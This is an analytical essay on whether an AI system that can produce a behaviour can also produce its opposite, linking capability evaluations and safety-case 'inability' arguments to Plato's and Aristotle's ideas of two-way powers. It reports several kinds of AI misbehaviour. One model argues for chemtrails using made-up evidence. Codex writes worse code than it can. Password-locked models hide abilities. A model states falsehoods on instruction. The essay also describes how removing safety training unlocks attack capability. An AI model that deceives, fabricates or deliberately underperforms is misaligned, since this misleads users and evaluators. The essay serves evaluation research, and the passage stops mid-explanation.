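# Whether an AI system able to produce a behaviour is also able to produce its opposite, and how capability evaluations test this

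## The question and the background it needs

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory whose truth they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI model that argued for or against the theory. Within each experiment, both groups talked to the same model, and only its written instructions differed. The conversations shifted beliefs substantially in both directions.

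The idea has a general form, the symmetry claim: a system able to produce a behaviour is also able to produce its opposite. It matters well beyond conspiracy theories, because developers often train a model for a useful skill, such as repairing software, whose opposite would do harm. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how much one reads into it. It comes in three strengths:

1. Shared knowledge: the two behaviours draw on the same knowledge.
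2. Both obtainable: someone can bring both behaviours out of the system, by instructions, further training or other means.
3. Equal skill: the system is as good at one behaviour as at the other.

Two opposite behaviours can draw on the same knowledge even when nobody is able to get the system to produce one of them. The overlap can also be partial. To argue for or against chemtrails (the supposed spraying of chemicals from aircraft), a model needs to know what believers suspect and what sort of evidence people find convincing. But in one conversation that Costello and colleagues print, the model argued for chemtrails with evidence it had made up, and an honest debunker does not need to make up evidence. A system can also produce both behaviours without their sharing anything, since it might have learned them separately, the way one person can both swim and play chess.

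The most demanding version of the claim is that a system is equally skilled at a behaviour and its opposite, which is hard to define without a common scale. In the conspiracy experiment, participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so a ten-point rise can be compared with a ten-point fall. Repairing software flaws and breaking into systems have no obvious common scale, since it is unclear how many repairs would equal one successful break-in.

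### What counts as an opposite

People use the word "opposite" for several quite different relations, and the claim may hold for one of them and fail for another.

Refusing a request and complying with it are opposites, but they can require different abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, describes tests of an OpenAI model on requests for help in evading screening, the checks that DNA manufacturers run for dangerous sequences. An early version without external filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. It is easy to believe that a model that complies could also refuse, because a refusal takes one sentence and no expertise. The inference that a model that refuses could also comply is much weaker, because a model may refuse to design a virus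 that it could not have designed anyway.

A model that knows the right answer to a question has the knowledge it needs to avoid giving it, but a model that gives a wrong answer may simply not know the right one. Only a pattern of errors can distinguish avoidance from ignorance. On a long test with four options per question, blind guessing scores about 25%, so a model that scores close to zero must be recognising the right answers somehow to avoid them. Some models do state falsehoods knowingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models did, when it judges the claims to be low in harm.

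Usually only one side of an argument is true, so a model may not be equally good at persuading someone toward a belief and away from it. These tasks otherwise seem the most evenly matched pair of opposites, since the audience, the conversation and the skills of argument are the same. Costello and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting a model to persuade better when it is right. True claims have more and better evidence behind them, and people do tell strong arguments from weak ones. But a model free to lie can pick the most compelling argument whether or not it is accurate, and a confident false "fact" may work as well as a real one. Neither line of reasoning establishes in advance that a model is equally good at both tasks.

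Repairing a program and attacking it both begin with finding a flaw. A repair then has to fix the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, while an attack has to use it against a defended system, often by chaining several flaws together. In mid-2026 OpenAI reported that two of its GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets. The models had the skill that repair and attack share but lacked much of what only an attack requires.

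A kind character and a cruel one are a different sort of opposite, because they raise a question about a model's disposition, roughly what it tends to do across many situations. The other pairs mostly raise questions about capability, what a model can do when someone gets it to do its best. A model that writes a convincing bully for a novel shows that it can portray cruelty, but not whether it would bully its own users. A model can also have the intended disposition without the capability to act on it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as intended, and points out that such a system may still fail for lack of ability.

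### How a language model comes by its behaviour

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It writes by choosing one fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which training determines.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection and adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is poor. Anthropic says the training data for its 5.1 models includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Such a collection almost certainly contains both conspiracy theories and rebuttals of them, and both descriptions of attacks and advice on preventing them. Predicting both kinds of text well requires learning something about both, which is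 one reason to expect a behaviour and its opposite to draw on shared knowledge.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so nobody has to supply the answers. Developers use both methods for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. The same methods can also undo safety training. For their first study, Costello and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in which further training had removed virtually all the safeguards. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without safety training, for testing.

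A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The conspiracy experiment used one system prompt to make the model argue against the theory and another to make it argue in favour. In a later study, the researchers added a line requiring the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

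An agent is a model connected to software that turns some of the model's output into actions, carries them out and feeds the results back as new text, repeating this until the task ends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, lists a typical set of tools: a web browser, a terminal in which the agent runs code with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. Tools make some opposite behaviours more dangerous, because an agent can carry out an attack on a computer that a model without tools could only describe.

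A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, using set tasks, a scoring rule and preferably a human score for comparison. For example, on a set of virology questions that include images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Refusals distort the results, because a model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that cannot answer. Anthropic found that several of its biological tests were prone to this problem and took some of the scores from an earlier helpful-only version of the model.

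### The inability argument

Evaluators care about the symmetry claim largely because of one common argument for releasing a model. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe can write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice is much older than modern AI: *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI systems, *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups and arranges them by how powerful the AI is:

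- Inability: the systems cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: they cannot cause one given the control measures around them.
- Trustworthiness: they could cause substantial harm but behave well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the systems to be safe.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define inability as being incapable of the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards", so a model that merely refuses does not qualify. In their template for computer attacks, the developer first picks the easiest route to harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, in this case hacking exercises on purpose-built systems, and measures whether the model lets the non-expert perform like someone a tier higher, a cybersecurity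 apprentice. If it does not, and if no easier route exists, the developer concludes that the model poses no unacceptable risk from familiar kinds of attack. This conclusion depends on how closely the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks.

Developers make models better at repairing software because customers want that. If the ability to attack software grows along with the ability to repair it, each improvement weakens the argument that a model is safe because it cannot attack, even if the developer trains the model only on repairs. If repair skills can improve without attack skills improving too, a developer could in principle sell a model that repairs software and keep demonstrating that it cannot attack. This inability argument can also fail for reasons unrelated to any link between the two skills. A model may have become better at attacks because its training included attacks,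 or because it became better at nearly everything.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on systems' inability to do harm, but that most later ones could not, because systems would eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capability. Around the start of 2025, Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of safety measures, as predicting that inability arguments would fail "over the next year".

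OpenAI stopped relying on the inability argument one domain at a time. Its Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too. In July 2025 OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity it still relied partly on the inability argument in mid-2026, when it rated the GPT-5.6 models below Critical because they failed to complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI then announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, had reached that level. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and build working exploits for previously unknown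 flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

The two models that followed in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Outside testing is consistent with the cybersecurity rating. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved a simulated company network that the institute had built without a deliberate way in. For computer attacks, OpenAI's safety case for these models must therefore rest on safeguards and on how the models tend to behave.

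Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for it. The public version therefore has the same underlying abilities as the restricted one.

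Anthropic still uses the inability argument in some cases, though. In the September card for the 5.1 models, it gave up the argument for known chemical and biological weapons, where it conservatively assumes that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training. It kept the argument for novel weapons, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic also relies on the limits of a less capable model. When a filter on the earlier Fable 5 blocks a biology request, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological ability and so can give a malicious user less help. And in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case against catastrophe from a misaligned model begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection.

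Automated AI research is the most disputed of the remaining uses. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its research pace attributable to AI. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's judgement on novel weapons for the newer model but rejected its judgement on research. Mowshowitz cited an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times.

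## The argument that knowing how to do a thing is knowing how to do its opposite

An earlier version of the symmetry claim appears in Greek philosophy, where it concerned human skills. It held that whoever knows how to do a thing also knows how to do its opposite. Philosophers now discuss this idea under the heading of two-way powers, each of which is a single power to do something or its opposite. *Introduction* (2026), which opens a journal issue on the subject, names Plato as the first Western author to discuss such powers and Aristotle as perhaps the philosopher most associated with them.

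### Plato's liars and runners

Plato's main discussion is in the dialogue *Lesser Hippias*, also known as *Hippias Minor*. Its translator Benjamin Jowett had some doubts about whether Plato wrote it, but thought the case for his authorship better than the case against. Hippias, a teacher who boasts of mastering nearly every art, says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus false, and that the truthful man and the false man are opposites. Socrates gets him to agree that liars have the power to deceive and know what they are doing. He then asks about 3 times 700. Hippias, a skilled arithmetician, could give the right answer at once, but he could also lie about it more consistently than an ignorant man, who might "stumble upon the truth" while trying to lie. Socrates finds the same in geometry and astronomy, and concludes that the person best able to tell the truth on a subject is also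 the person best able to lie about it.

Socrates is right that an expert can lie more consistently than an ignorant person, but how much this matters depends on the question. In his example, the question is what 3 times 700 is. Someone who cannot multiply and names a number at random will almost never say 2,100, so an ignorant liar does nearly as well as an expert. If the question is whether 3 times 700 is more than 2,000, an ignorant liar who guesses will tell the truth about half the time, while an expert can lie every time. A successful liar also needs to be believed, which is not a skill that arithmetic teaches.

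Later in the dialogue, Socrates compares people who do badly on purpose with people who cannot help it. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can only run slowly, and a wrestler who falls on purpose is a better wrestler. An archer who misses on purpose has a better mind for archery, and a doctor who harms the body on purpose is more skilled in medicine. Hippias accepts all of this. The fast runner is no better than the slow one at running slowly, but can also run fast. The example therefore supports the inference that someone who can do a thing well can also do it badly, but not the reverse.

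### Aristotle's explanation

In the dialogue, Plato's experts can do both things, but he says little about why. Aristotle gives a reason in the second chapter of Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*. He writes that heat can only heat, while the medical art can produce both disease and health, because medicine is a kind of knowledge, and knowledge consists in an account (in Greek, a *logos*) of what something is. The account of health also explains disease, because disease is the absence of health.

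This creates a puzzle, which Aristotle takes up in chapter 5 and which *Introduction* explains. When a fire is near some wax and nothing gets in the way, the fire heats the wax. If medicine worked in the same way, a doctor in front of a patient would make the patient healthy and ill at once, which is impossible. Something besides the medical knowledge must therefore settle the matter, and Aristotle's answer is "desire or choice". The whole argument runs:

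1. A skill rests on an account of the thing it produces.
2. An account of a thing is also an account of its absence.
3. So a person with the skill can produce either the thing or its absence.
4. Something other than the skill, namely desire or choice, decides which of the two the person produces.

### Skills with no account behind them

Many people do things well without being able to explain how. Aristotle separates powers that people have from birth, such as the senses, from those they get by habit, such as flute playing, and those they get by learning, such as the arts. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, reports a suggestion by the translator W. D. Ross that even a habit like flute playing includes "a certain amount of logos", or a plan of action. If Ross is right, the argument might cover flute playing too. Otherwise, a flute player may still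 be able to play out of tune on purpose, but something else would have to explain it, such as control over breath and fingers, and each habit would need its own explanation.

A bare definition may also not be enough. Kim Frost, one of the main contributors to the recent debate, argues in a 2026 paper that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge. For medicine, as *Introduction* summarises the view, this means an account that connects health to many other things, including how warm the body is and whether its condition is even throughout. This makes the argument more believable for the people it covers, but it covers fewer people. A village healer who knows only that a certain herb brings down fevers has a useful ability, but is left out for lack of an account of health.

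### What an account of a thing reveals about its absence

Aristotle qualifies his premise that the same account explains a thing and its absence, adding "only not in the same way". Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, traces this qualification to a difference in how the two are defined. An ancient commentary defines health as the due measure of hot and wet elements in a living being, and disease as the lack of that measure. The definition of disease therefore contains the definition of health, which does not mention disease. Health is also a single condition, whereas a body can fall short of it in innumerable ways that have nothing else in common.

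It follows that someone with only an account of health knows what all diseases share but cannot tell one disease from another. This may be enough for a doctor who wants to make an enemy ill and does not care how, but causing a particular illness requires knowledge of it that the account of health does not contain.

Plato's arithmetic example resembles that of health and disease, since 3 times 700 has one true answer and endlessly many false ones. Other skills fit the argument less well. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, grants that it may work for medicine, which has a fairly clear goal, but asks what the corresponding absence would be for knowledge of chemistry, French or mathematics. A false answer is a plausible candidate in mathematics, but it is harder to think of one for French. People can use their French to do harm, but an insult in good French uses the same knowledge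 as a compliment, and neither is the absence of the other.

In some pairs of opposites, both are positive accomplishments. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates claims that whoever is best at hitting is also best at guarding against blows, and that a good guard of a camp is also a good thief. Nawar (2021), in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, finds the claim about hitting and guarding "not especially plausible", and points out that many skills, such as making shoes, have no obvious corresponding guarding activity. Aristotle's argument does not support Socrates' claim, because guarding well takes much more than not hitting. A boxer who understood everything about punches might still be too slow to block them.

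Even for a single craft, it can be unclear which opposite the account covers. Grgić argues that the relevant opposite of building a house is not demolishing one but building an unusable one, for example with a roof likely to fall on the residents. Aristotle's puzzle about producing both opposites at once supposes a builder with loose bricks and timber, who has nothing yet to demolish. Elsewhere Aristotle assigns building and demolishing to the same power. But almost anyone could have knocked down a small Greek house of clay bricks, while building a deliberately unsafe house takes a builder's knowledge.

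### From knowing to producing

Knowing what health is may not be enough to know how to produce disease. Aristotle partly answers this objection in his description of how a doctor reasons, which Grgić quotes from another book of the *Metaphysics*. The doctor reasons that for the patient to be healthy, the body must be in an even state; for that, it must have warmth; and so on, until he reaches something he can do himself. On this account, the skill includes knowing the steps towards health as well as its definition. Frost, in a passage that Steward quotes, infers that a doctor who wants to do harm "just reverses relevant orders of reasoning".

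The reversal works when each step is necessary. If nobody can be healthy without warmth, then keeping a patient cold will prevent health. But a treatment is often only one of several ways to recover, and in that case leaving it out does no harm. A doctor who knows that cold would prevent health also needs some way to keep the patient cold.

Nawar finds in Plato a better reason to expect that someone with the means to produce a result also has the means to produce its opposite. Many ancient writers thought of health as a balance, for instance between hot and cold. Some patients are too hot and others too cold, so a competent healer must be able both to cool a body and to warm it, and can therefore also push a healthy body out of balance. Similarly, a helmsman has to be able to turn the ship either way, and can therefore steer it onto the rocks as well as away from them. This reasoning does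 not depend on definitions. It applies to skills that consist in adjusting something up and down or left and right, and gives no reason to expect the same of other skills.

Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle thought that exercising knowledge includes producing a change. On the usual reading, healing and harming are two exercises of medical knowledge. His comparison with heat supports this, since heating is a change that a hot thing brings about. Campbell argues instead that exercising medical knowledge means contemplating health or disease, and that changing a patient takes further causes, including desire. The evidence is that Aristotle applies the same principle, that one body of knowledge covers both opposites, to the study of being in general, which produces nothing. On either reading, a doctor can heal and harm. But if Campbell is right, Aristotle's principle establishes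 only the first strength of the symmetry claim, shared knowledge, and a person also needs means and a motive to produce both behaviours.

The argument does not support the claim that someone who can do a thing can do its opposite equally well. A good doctor, for example, could be bad at poisoning people. Aristotle ends the chapter by saying that whoever does a thing well must be able to do it, while "he who does it merely need not also do it well".

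Grgić goes further and denies that medicine is "genuinely two-sided", since doctors can produce disease only because they can produce health. Raising and lowering an arm would be two-sided, since neither ability depends on the other. Grgić considers the objection that anyone can harm a patient by giving the wrong drugs, even with no medical knowledge. Grgić replies that someone who sets out to build a house without knowing how will succeed or fail by luck, and only a builder can decide to build a bad one. This reply is convincing for people who try to do the job properly and fail, but much less so for someone who has learned that one plant is poisonous and serves it to a guest. That person harms reliably and on purpose without being able to heal. It is therefore much safer to infer that someone who can heal can also harm than to infer the reverse.

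### Skill and character

At the end of *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates extends the argument from skills to virtue. If justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, then the just person is the one best able to do wrong on purpose. He concludes that a man who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias cannot agree, and Socrates replies that he cannot agree with himself either. According to *Introduction*, some scholars think Plato accepted the conclusion, because Socrates affirms that virtue is like a craft. Others think Plato meant the conclusion to refute that comparison.

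At the start of Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that a science or faculty relates to opposites, but a state of character does not. Justice is the state that makes people act justly and wish for what is just, so it does not also produce injustice. He compares it to health, which leads people to walk only as a healthy person would.

For Grgić, the decisive difference between a skill and a virtue is what leads a person to act on it. A doctor uses medical knowledge because of a separate desire, which may be to cure a patient or to take revenge on one. A virtue already includes the desire and the decision, so a person needs no separate motive to act on it. The fourth step of the argument, that something else decides which opposite a person produces, is therefore true of skills but false of character. A just person can still understand injustice. In fact, Grgić notes, Aristotle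 thinks only the virtuous person can explain why some actions are bad.

Aristotle's answer to Socrates seems right, and it is consistent with the claim about skills. An honest accountant knows how to falsify books, probably better than a dishonest amateur does. Her honesty stops her, and if she lost it, she could falsify them without learning anything new. But Aristotle's answer assumes that a person's character is already settled. An accountant who has never falsified anything may have a settled character, or may never have had a good enough reason to cheat.

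### Doing the opposite and doing nothing

Much of the modern debate concerns another pair of opposites, acting and not acting. Campbell distinguishes a power for contraries, such as healing and harming, from a power for contradictories, which is a power to act or not act. Steward sets out a dilemma that Frost has posed for anyone who believes in two-way powers. Suppose someone has the power to cry or to refrain from crying. If a single description covers both, the power goes only one way, just as being able to cry on any day of the week is not a seven-way power. If no single description covers both, the person has two ordinary one-way powers. Frost responds by returning to Aristotle's example of medicine, where the same knowledge explains the steps towards health and the steps away from it. Frost adds in the 2026 paper that two-way powers in this sense have little to do with freedom.

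Steward defends the power to act or refrain by reinterpreting "ways" as ways that events might go, and holds that the power itself has only one kind of exercise. Someone with the ability and opportunity to sing may sing or stay silent, but staying silent is not an exercise of the power to sing. Water, by contrast, must dissolve copper sulphate once the conditions are right. Steward thinks many animals have this freedom to act or not, and that Aristotle recognised it in the chapter on desire and choice. Campbell objects that the passage concerns only rational powers, and that Steward relies partly on the words "the animal", which appear in Ross's translation but not in the Greek.

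The dispute matters for the symmetry claim because refraining usually takes little skill. A singer who can stay silent may not be able to sing a quarter-tone flat on purpose, and a doctor who can leave a patient alone may not know how to poison one. Refraining produces the opposite only where inaction is enough to bring it about, as when a doctor withholds a treatment knowing that the patient will get worse without it.

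If an AI system is like medicine, which can produce both health and disease, different instructions could be enough to produce the opposite behaviour. The system might then be able to fail a test on purpose, as Plato's runner can lose a race. If it is like heat, which can only warm, someone would have to change the system itself. It may also be like the flute player, with a habit formed by long practice and perhaps no explanation of what it does.

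## What it means for a model to have a capability, and what a disposition is

People usually find it easy to distinguish what someone can do from what they tend to do. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that someone may be able to recite the alphabet in the middle of a samba without having any tendency to do so. Conversely, many people are disposed to miss their first deadlines, which nobody would call an ability.

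AI researchers make the same distinction between capabilities and dispositions, although papers such as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) call a disposition a "propensity". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases and stylistic preferences.

Capability and disposition are hard to tell apart because evaluators mostly see only behaviour, which depends on both. Cognitive scientists have a similar problem, and distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity is expressed on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs, but fails a test of this because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

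Anwar and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted definition of "capability". In practice, researchers say that a model has a capability if it does well on tasks that seem to require it. Anwar and colleagues describe three more careful definitions. A capability could be good performance over an explicitly stated set of inputs, or a part of the network that carries out the relevant computation, whether or not that part is ever active. It could also be a hidden factor that explains the scores of many models on many tests, similar to the factors psychologists use to explain people's test scores. Looking for the computation would be the most direct way to find an ability that a model never shows, but researchers cannot yet do this reliably.

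### Succeeding if it tried

According to the conditional analysis, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1912, someone is able to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this analysis to AI. Their short version is that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". In the full version, a model is able to do X if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across tasks, the model succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at X. These conditions include the prompt and the settings that govern how the model picks its words.

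The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. A program that picked every word at random would sometimes answer an arithmetic question correctly, but nobody would say it could do arithmetic.

Harding and Sharadin judge whether a model is "trying" by its behaviour, so the word implies no effort or intention on the model's part. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when the question becomes 24 + 34 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer "57" to everything also gets 23 + 34 right, but it fails the test because its answer does not change with the numbers.

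To measure a capability on this account, an evaluator gives the model many tasks under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Refusals are discarded, so they do not count as failures. The model has the capability if the success rate is high under at least one set of conditions. A model that attempts only a few tasks provides little evidence, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases. Their test is also limited for some abilities, such as translation, because almost any change to the input may change the right answer, so there may be no irrelevant change to make.

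### Masked abilities and attempts that cannot happen

Philosophers have two main objections to the simple conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses. She presumably had the ability to make it, yet it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried. Vetter and Jaster describe someone who can do a handstand but would fall over if he tried it drunk or on a shaky boat. In their terms, the drink or the boat "masks" the ability, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass.

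Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success only under some set of conditions, so masks are not much of a problem for it. A bad prompt is a mask, like the shaky boat. A model that does badly with one prompt and well with another had the ability in both cases.

The other objection concerns people who cannot try. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders cannot bring himself to touch one. He would try only if he did not have the phobia, and then he would presumably succeed, so the analysis wrongly credits him with the ability. Vetter and Jaster discuss two replies. The philosopher Michael Fara denies that anything has a disposition to behave in some way under conditions it cannot be in, which has the odd result that a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Kadri Vihvelin replies that in some contexts it is right to say that such a person is able to touch a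 spider but unable to try, and in others that he is simply unable to touch one. Vetter and Jaster think neither reply works, because having an ability, in at least one important sense, requires being able to initiate the action.

This objection matters more for AI, because safety training aims to produce models that never attempt certain things. But while nobody else can make the attempt for a person with a phobia, a user who wants an exploit supplies the aim for a model, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove its refusals. For misuse, then, what matters most is whether anyone can get the model to make the attempt. Whether the model would ever start matters much more if the worry is that it will do harm on its own.

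### Possessing a capability without showing it

A definition that avoids the idea of trying comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, who needed one in order to build models with deliberately hidden abilities. They define three terms:

- A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task.
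- It possesses a capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.
- A capability is hidden from someone if a prompt that brings it out exists but that person does not know which prompt it is.

The definition's example of a reasonable prompt asks a model to imitate a professional translator when translating single words from French to English. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not reasonable. Many prompts fall in between, such as one with a page of grammar and 20 translated words, and the definition gives no cutoff.

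On this definition, a capability can be hidden from some people but not others. A developer who trained a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password knows how to elicit the ability, but an outside auditor does not. The definition also makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an evaluator can try thousands of prompts and still miss the one that works.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities that a little fine-tuning could bring out. It therefore covers what someone could do with a model through a chat window, but not what they could do with a copy of its weights.

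### Doing worse than it can

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, defines capability more broadly. Under its definition, a model is capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by altering the model's internals, or by any other technique that draws on the model's latent abilities. A model is also capable of a task if it can do another task known to require the first.

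The paper uses this to define misalignment. A model is misaligned with a user's intent if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, and it can both produce the preferred output and tell when the user wants each one.

To test Codex for this, the researchers gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples. The examples were correct in some runs and contained subtle bugs in others. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex was therefore capable of better code than it wrote after the buggy examples.

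The case is weaker for the other condition, that Codex could distinguish users who wanted good code from users who did not. The researchers assumed that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction, but did not report doing so. They also considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model, but thought this unlikely to explain much because its training data already contained plenty of poor code. Whichever explanation is right, someone who tested Codex only after showing it buggy examples would have underestimated its coding ability.

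### A working formula

These definitions have enough in common to support a simple formula. Let an elicitation method be any way of getting a model to do its best, such as a prompt, a set of tools or a round of further training. Then:

Capability(X, b) = the highest success rate at X that any elicitation method costing at most b achieves.

Disposition(X, S) = the average rate at which the model does X across the situations in S, each weighted by how often it occurs.

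The budget b covers money, computing time, expertise and training data. An evaluator also has to state what access to the model the budget assumes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details to include, such as the exact model version, the tools, the settings and any limit on the number of queries. The elicitation method must not give the model the answer, for the reason Greenblatt and colleagues give.

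Suppose users send a model 1,000 different requests for working exploits. It complies with 20, so its disposition to comply with requests in this set is 2%. Fourteen of the 20 attempts work, so an evaluator who counts refusals as failures would report a success rate of 1.4%. A version of the same model without safety training attempts all 1,000 and succeeds at 700. The model's capability is therefore at least 70% for anyone with the resources to remove its safety training.

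Harding and Sharadin's method would give the same 70% without retraining, by discarding the 980 refusals and scoring the remaining 20 attempts. But 20 is a small sample, and the model may have attempted those requests because they were unusually easy.

For someone who can only send prompts, the effect of a 2% compliance rate also depends on whether the model complies at random. If it has a 2% chance of complying each time, a user who sends the same request 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. If it always complies with the same 20 requests out of 1,000 and always refuses the other 980, repeating a refused request doesn't help.

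Suppose the same invented model successfully repairs 75% of the flaws that users ask it to repair, and never refuses. In ordinary use it seems far better at repair (75%) than at attack (1.4%). Without safety training, the figures are 75% and 70%. The gap in ordinary use is a bad reason to reject the symmetry claim, because most of it comes from refusals. The figures without safety training are better evidence that the model can produce both behaviours, but they do not establish equal skill, since the repair tasks may have been easier than the attacks.

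Measured capability is normally a minimum, because nobody tries every method of eliciting it, but it can also be too high. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and reports the best score, part of that score will be luck, so the best prompt needs to be tested again on new tasks. Measured disposition depends on which situations are tested. A model that complies with 2% of harmful requests in ordinary wording may comply with many more when users disguise their purpose, so a low rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the model will respond to determined attackers.

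### Three readings of "can"

Saying that a model can do something may mean at least three things, depending on how much effort is allowed. Someone might get the model to do it by prompting, by a little further training, or by training it from scratch. Each level of effort includes the lower ones, so a model that does it when prompted has the capability in all three senses. If prompting fails, the model may still have the capability in the other two.

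For people who use a model as the developer offers it, the relevant reading of "capability" is what the model can be prompted to do. Under this reading, the symmetry claim holds for the conspiracy experiment, at least in the sense that both behaviours are obtainable, since Costello and colleagues changed only the written instructions. It fails for a model that refuses every request for an attack, however the request is worded. This reading risks being too generous. Anwar and colleagues report a mathematical result that one relatively small model can be constructed to approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. If ordinary models were like that, any model could be prompted to do anything, and the symmetry claim would be trivially true. But the construction needs hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces anything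 similar.

When someone has a model's weights, or the developer lets them fine-tune it, the relevant sense of capability is what the model can do after a little further training. The Codex paper treats success after light fine-tuning as proof that the original model had the capability. Harding and Sharadin, more cautiously, regard the fine-tuned model as a new model, whose success is indirect evidence about the original if the fine-tuning took very little computation. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model and use the result either way.

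It is harder to say how much training counts as "a little". The Codex paper's standard is much less data than pretraining, but even a thousandth of a pretraining set of ten trillion words would be ten billion words, enough to teach a model a great deal it did not know. The type of training does not settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

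Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns in fine-tuning. A latent ability and an absent one can have the same score before training, but the latent one may need very little data to surface. Their measure works as follows:

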